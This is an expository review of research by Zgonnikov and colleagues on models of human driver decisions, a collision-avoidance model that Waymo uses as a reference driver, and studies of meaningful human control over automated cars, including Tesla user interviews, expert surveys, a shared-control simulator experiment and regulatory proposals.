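The left-turn and overtaking models describe one person reacting to a car that follows a script, whereas drivers merging from two lanes react to each other. The merging model that Zgonnikov published with Siebinga and Abbink in 2024 covers the drivers' pedal inputs as well as who goes first. Schumann and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can plan only to a limited extent under time pressure, but also count it among the models built for a single type of situation.

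Zgonnikov, van Niekerk and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking and response times in *Now or never* to study how attention and decision making interact when a driver joins a highway. The drift-diffusion models described above assume that the driver observes the gap continuously. A merging driver also has to watch the road ahead, so they probably gather evidence about the gap in glances.

### Avoiding a collision

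A driver in an emergency has more than two options and may have to change plan halfway through. Schumann and colleagues modelled these situations in a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, using active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise the surprise they expect. "Surprise" here means how far an outcome is from what the person prefers, so a crash is very surprising.

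The simulated driver always has a plan for the next six seconds. Every 0.2 seconds, the model estimates the other car's position and speed from the size and growth of its image and generates 75 possible futures for it. At first, most of these futures are based on the assumption that the other car will obey the rules of the road. Once it breaks them, for example by leaving its lane, the model stops relying on that assumption.

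The model then calculates how badly the current plan would turn out and adds the result to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the simulated driver looks for a new plan, weighing the risk of a collision against harsh braking, lost speed and leaving the lane. Evidence accumulation determines when the driver reacts, and a separate process determines how. Zgonnikov's double-well model of stick balancing separates the two in the same way.

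In one simulation, the car in front brakes while both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

The researchers tuned the model by hand on two situations. They used published response times and records of real driving for a car braking ahead, and a simulator study from Leeds for an oncoming car entering the driver's lane. They then tested the model, without further tuning, on a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right into the driver's path at a junction.

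The model reproduced people's failures as well as their successes. When the oncoming car headed straight at them, most people in Leeds crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. The proposed explanation is that drivers cannot tell which way the other car will go and expect it to return to its lane, so they wait too long. When the model could consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52% of its runs. At the Canadian junction, its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's.

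The model's behaviour at the junction is the best evidence that it generalises, although the researchers had to program in the traffic rule. The model also has clear weaknesses. It steered at least half a second later than people when the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, and its reaction times varied less than theirs. It assumes that the other car never responds to the driver, and it has 13 hand-tuned parameters.

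The results provide less evidence about active inference itself. Schumann and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time. Without evidence accumulation, the model reacted much faster than people do. But removing the value it assigns to gathering information, a distinctive part of the theory, made almost no difference in these situations. The researchers acknowledge that without this part, the model would resemble an established engineering method for planning under uncertainty. They keep the part because it matters when something blocks the driver's view.

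### A yardstick for automated cars

The robotaxi company Waymo already uses the model, which it calls ReD ("Reference Driver"), to judge its cars. It compares ReD's response in a dangerous situation with that of its driving system (Waymo, 2026). ReD covers both when a person would react and what they would do, while an earlier Waymo model covered mainly the timing. ReD needs no human annotation, so it could run on thousands of situations.

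In IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026), Zgonnikov says that the model can help establish whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, and that it would let authorities set clear, measurable requirements for manufacturers.

A requirement of this kind would depend on what sort of driver the model represents. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful, competent human driver", but the researchers tuned it to match what ordinary volunteers did, including their crashes. A car that did as well as the model could still crash in most of the head-on cases. Regulators might reasonably ask for more, particularly as a computer does not need the 0.2 seconds a person takes to move a foot, but they could not use the model to decide how much more.

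Waymo's involvement also matters if the model is to become a public standard. Four of the paper's seven authors worked for the company, including Johan Engström, who is credited with conceiving the study. Schumann, at Delft, wrote the software and ran the analysis, and Waymo paid for part of his research. Zgonnikov helped supervise the work and obtain the funding. Two US patent applications disclosed in the paper may cover its techniques.

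Waymo has helped to design a standard that its own cars would have to meet. It says it is working with regulators and standards bodies, including SAE, to reach agreement on how to use such models. This does not make the results wrong, and the researchers have released their code and simulation data for others to check. But the code's licence covers only research, teaching and scientific publication, so a rival manufacturer would probably need separate permission to test its own cars against the model.

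## Studies of meaningful human control over automated driving

Engineers cannot build the tracking and tracing conditions directly into an automated car, because the conditions set a goal without specifying how software could recognise a moral reason or how anyone would check that a driver understands the system well enough. Zgonnikov and his colleagues have tried to make the conditions more concrete, and then to find out whether drivers' experience and behaviour can show when a car meets them.

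### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues considered an imaginary car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. Its driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and take over when an alarm sounds. The manufacturer advertises the car's independence, and the car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

They argued that meaningful control over such a system requires four properties, starting with an explicit "moral operational design domain". Engineers use "operational design domain" for the conditions, such as road types and weather, in which an automated system can work. The researchers added what the system ought to do. Everyone knows that a hammer is meant for nails, even though it can injure someone. An automated car's limits are less obvious because its purposes, which may include preventing crashes, saving time and giving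 older people more independence, can conflict. Software can keep a car within a geographical area, but moral boundaries are unclear because people disagree about them. The researchers therefore wanted people, not the car, to decide when to cross one.

The driver and the car also need compatible representations of the situation and of each other's abilities. It can be dangerous if the driver believes the car is in control while its software treats the driver as in control. The car needs a representation of other people too, and its designers have to decide whether to include only a pedestrian's position and path or also estimates of their age and intentions. Zgonnikov's models of drivers are relevant here because the researchers recommend building tested models of human behaviour into the software that plans a car's interactions.

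The third property concerns fairness to the person in charge, who should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The driver of the imaginary car has the authority to brake or steer at any time, but may lack the ability after losing track of the traffic, or if the alarm sounds at the last second. The same problem arises in the paper's other example, in which an AI system scores video interviews with job applicants. A manager who signs off on its recommendations without assessing the applicants has the final say but little real control.

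Finally, explicit links must connect the system's actions to the people responsible for them. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system's design or use should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Investigators should be able to trace an accident back to the decisions that led to it. The researchers acknowledged that this requirement is stricter than the original tracing condition and becomes difficult to meet when many people and technologies contribute to one outcome.

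Critics had said that meaningful human control was ill-defined, ignored the context in which systems operate, and gave designers no concrete guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and his colleagues replied that all four properties are necessary, although together they may not be sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, so improving any of them increases meaningful human control, but a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control.

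The four properties address the complaint about guidance well, because they show designers where to look for problems, but they only partly address the charge of vagueness. The researchers left open how much of each property is enough, so two engineers could accept all four and still disagree about whether a particular car passes. They also conceded that people fully in control of a system can use it unethically.

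### What Tesla users described

Zgonnikov next worked with Lucas Suryana, a doctoral candidate in Delft's transport department, on how meaningful human control relates to drivers' experiences. They used 103 existing interviews with people who had access to Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which was a Level 2 system despite its name.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed 99 of the interviews. A program searched the transcripts for words about driving, such as "brake", near words about safety or trust. To test tracking, the researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted in each case.

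Drivers felt safe or trusted the car in 63 of the 64 instances in which its acceleration, braking, lane changing or lane keeping matched what they wanted, and in 15 of the 61 in which it did not. One driver felt "very safe" because they kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another was impressed when the car moved into a lane that looked no faster but was faster ten seconds later.

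The strong overall link is less informative than it looks because the researchers judged both tracking and feelings from the same remarks. A driver explaining why the car felt unsafe is unlikely to describe it doing what they wanted. The exceptions are more interesting, although some are debatable. One driver liked that the car kept its indicator on throughout a lane change. The researchers counted this as a failure of tracking because human drivers often signal more briefly, but the driver arguably had good reason to want the longer signal.

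The exceptions also differ in what they mean for control. Drivers who feel safe because taking over is easy have the kind of ability that the third property requires, but those who feel safe because the car's decisions seem better than their own may be less ready to intervene when the car is wrong.

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (2025), the team returned to the interviews and examined tracing as well. This time they measured tracking by whether each of four safety features had behaved as Tesla described and whether the driver felt safe with it. Lane departure avoidance and blind-spot monitoring met both criteria in more than 80% of instances, while emergency braking and collision warnings did so less often. No driver felt positive about a feature that had not worked as described. The earlier study had found satisfied drivers in similar cases, but it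 had compared the car's actions with the driver's wishes rather than with the manufacturer's description.

To assess tracing, the researchers asked whether drivers stayed alert with their hands on the wheel, were ready to correct the car, and accepted responsibility for it. Tesla had warned the drivers that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", but they still did not follow the safety instructions consistently. Their confidence varied, and they behaved differently with the standard Autopilot than with the Beta. Tesla had chosen these drivers partly for their safety scores, and the interviewers had recruited them largely through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, so ordinary owners might supervise the car less carefully.

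### Experts and the cyclist

Both Tesla studies left out most of the people whose reasons might matter, such as other road users. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) took a wider view in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asking 18 experts what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, and their fields included engineering, ethics, psychology and law.

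The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, comfort, efficiency, local customs and giving a driver enough warning before handing back control. Five of the categories, including environmental responsibility and public acceptance, each came from a single expert. The list is therefore a useful set of considerations, but it doesn't measure how widely experts agree on them.

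The experts then watched a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but the car may not cross the double yellow line, and there is no passing zone in sight. The researchers asked the experts what would happen next and why.

Some experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist, because its designers would have programmed it to obey the law and avoid risk. Others expected it to overtake, often because the human would lose patience and take over. Several also said that the car *should* overtake. The only expert who said it should stay behind was also the only one with a legal background. The researchers had deliberately not asked what the car ought to do, so these counts do not show how opinion was divided across the whole group.

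The experts treated safety as non-negotiable but thought other considerations could override the traffic rule. They disagreed, however, about what putting safety first required. For some it meant staying out of the opposite lane, while for others it meant passing the cyclist, because a car that follows a cyclist for a long time can make the cyclist anxious and hold up the traffic behind. One expert also pointed out that a car that accepted no risk might never move.

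### A decision layer

If experts weigh reasons differently, a car needs some way of combining them. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, proposed a method that scores each path the car might take. In their version of the cyclist example, the score is

S = B(w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are scores from 0 to 1 for how well the path suits a policymaker, the driver and the cyclist. The policymaker's score falls as the car leaves its lane. The driver's falls after the car has been stuck behind the cyclist for too long. The cyclist's falls when the car comes too close or follows for too long. Each w is the weight the designers give to one of the three, and the weights add up to 1. B is a penalty for unequal weights. It is 1 when the weights are all equal and 0 when any of them is 0.

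The researchers compared four paths on a simulated rural road with no oncoming traffic. The car could stay behind the cyclist or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but the ranking changed with the weights.

This result fits poorly with the method's aim of reflecting human reasons, because the experts had put safety first. The method adds the scores, so a gain for the driver or policymaker can make up for a loss of safety for the cyclist. It also averages each score over the whole path, so a brief close pass has little effect on the average. If distances are in metres, coming one metre closer than the cyclist's safe distance lowers the score at that moment only from 1 to 0.82. A firm minimum distance would match the experts' view better.

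The penalty B doesn't solve the problem, because it depends only on the weights. For any given set of weights, it multiplies every path's score by the same amount, so it can't change which path ranks first. It can show designers that they are neglecting someone, but they still have to choose the weights. The method's advantage is that it makes this choice visible, so other people can challenge it.

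The scoring method became part of Suryana (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that Zgonnikov co-supervised with Simeon Calvert and Bart van Arem. The thesis proposes adding a supervisory layer to a car's existing planning software, so manufacturers would not need to design a new controller. In the cyclist simulation, the layer searches for alternatives when the current path's score falls below 0.7. Suryana told IO+ that a car following every rule perfectly will sometimes create uncomfortable situations, because people in traffic constantly take one another into account.

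### Steering against a silent failure

In their 2026 simulator study, George and colleagues recorded how people drove and asked them about it straight afterwards, whereas the interviews relied on what people remembered and chose to mention. They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers in Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back.

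The car travelled along a winding rural road at a constant 50 km/h, which the drivers could not change. In each trial they had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding five oncoming ones. After practising, each person drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four times in each of two modes.

The two modes were haptic shared control, in which the driver and automation steer together, and traded control, in which authority switches between them. In traded control, the automation stopped steering completely when the driver applied more than a small force. It began to take over again once the driver's force had stayed below that level for more than a second.

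In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them, and would hit them unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers that the system was still in development and that they must step in if it behaved unsafely.

The researchers found four of the eight differences they had predicted between the modes. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, intervened more often, used less peak force and kept a larger safety margin before a collision. The first two results are harder to interpret because the researchers detected reactions and interventions differently in each mode. They looked for moments when driver and automation pushed against each other under shared control, and when the driver pushed hard enough to take over under traded control. Some of the difference in these two results may therefore come from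 the definitions. The comparisons of force and safety margin do not have this problem.

After each automated trial, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five of the statements, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle", came from the four properties. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the way people drove, for example that people who reacted faster would feel more in control.

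The data confirmed only one of the 15. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. This result is fairly solid because it would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for running 15 tests. But the car followed a path recorded in advance and never adapted to the driver, so it did not understand anyone's intentions. People can apparently feel understood because a machine resists them less, so a manufacturer could raise this rating by softening the steering without making the car more responsive to human reasons.

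Another statistically significant link was the opposite of the expected one, as drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control. The researchers doubted that confidence had made these drivers complacent, because shared control had produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But their analysis had already allowed for the difference between the modes, so confident drivers could still have become complacent and reacted later within each mode. The researchers also suggested that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may give a stronger feeling of control. The result would not remain significant after the same correction for multiple tests, so it may also be chance.

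The 13 other predictions could be wrong, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the links. The researchers also averaged most driving measures over a whole trial, while drivers often commented on single moments, such as the car pulling back into the lane too early. Suryana similarly concludes in the thesis that driving data can show something about tracking during particular events, but cannot show whether the tracing condition holds.

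Ratings alone are no better as a test of control. Drivers felt highly responsible in both modes, although they could not brake. The researchers concluded that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even if the system limited what they could do about a failure. The third property is meant to prevent this mismatch between responsibility and the ability to act. In their 2025 interview study, Suryana and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed drivers for crashes even when the system had left them little chance to respond; drivers may accept that blame too readily.

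Neither the ratings nor the driving data can therefore show that a car is under meaningful human control. They are more useful together, because a mismatch between them can reveal a problem, such as a driver who feels in control but reacts too late. The study also covers only part of the concept, since it did not test the moral domain, which was the same in both modes, or whether investigators could trace a failure back to the people who designed the system.

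### Drivers, vehicles and regulation

Zgonnikov set out his views on regulation most fully in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), an article he wrote with Calvert. It draws on a workshop in Delft with 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. Calvert and Zgonnikov warn that they do not necessarily agree with the experts' statements.

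The experts said that drivers' control at SAE Levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful. In their view, drivers trust these systems too much, misunderstand their own role and sometimes don't know which mode the car is in. They also blamed manufacturers for exaggerating what their cars can do, and said that driving tests still concentrate on ordinary cars. They proposed assessing drivers regularly throughout their lives, training them more in simulators, and certifying each software update as well as the original car.

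Calvert and Zgonnikov reach much the same conclusion in the parts they wrote in their own voice. They argue that current cars, regulations and road practice fall short of meaningful human control and that this has already led to accidents. They call it unrealistic to expect a Level 3 driver to stay vigilant and ready to take over at all times. The SAE standard requires less of Level 3 drivers, who may stop watching the road as long as they respond when the car asks them to take over. The objection is therefore stronger for Level 2, where drivers must supervise constantly.

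Calvert and Zgonnikov also support continuous assessment of both drivers and vehicles, mainly because a car's behaviour used to come from a trained human, whereas an automated car has behaviour of its own that can change with an update. Regulators can therefore no longer just test the driver and the car separately, and must also examine how they behave together. Calvert and Zgonnikov want cars to remain safe when either the technology or the human fails. They think the law must spell out who is liable after a crash, but they consider it equally important to give drivers, manufacturers, road authorities and other road users the means to prevent one.

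The case for testing drivers and cars together is convincing, and the steering experiment supports it, since the same people behaved differently when the form of control changed. The article supports its specific remedies less well. It contains no trial of continuous assessment or estimate of its cost, and 11 invited experts are a narrow basis for national policy. Calvert and Zgonnikov also claim that no other approach covers the social and technical problems of automated vehicles as fully as meaningful human control, but they do not compare it with any alternative in detail.

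Regulators would also need a test that works. George and colleagues suggest that experiments like theirs could help authorities approve new cars and assess drivers. That would fit Zgonnikov's wish for measurable requirements, but most of the measures they tried did not predict how drivers felt, and drivers' feelings were not proof that they had control. An authority could already use such an experiment to find out whether people manage to avoid the motorcyclist, but not yet to set a pass mark for meaningful human control.
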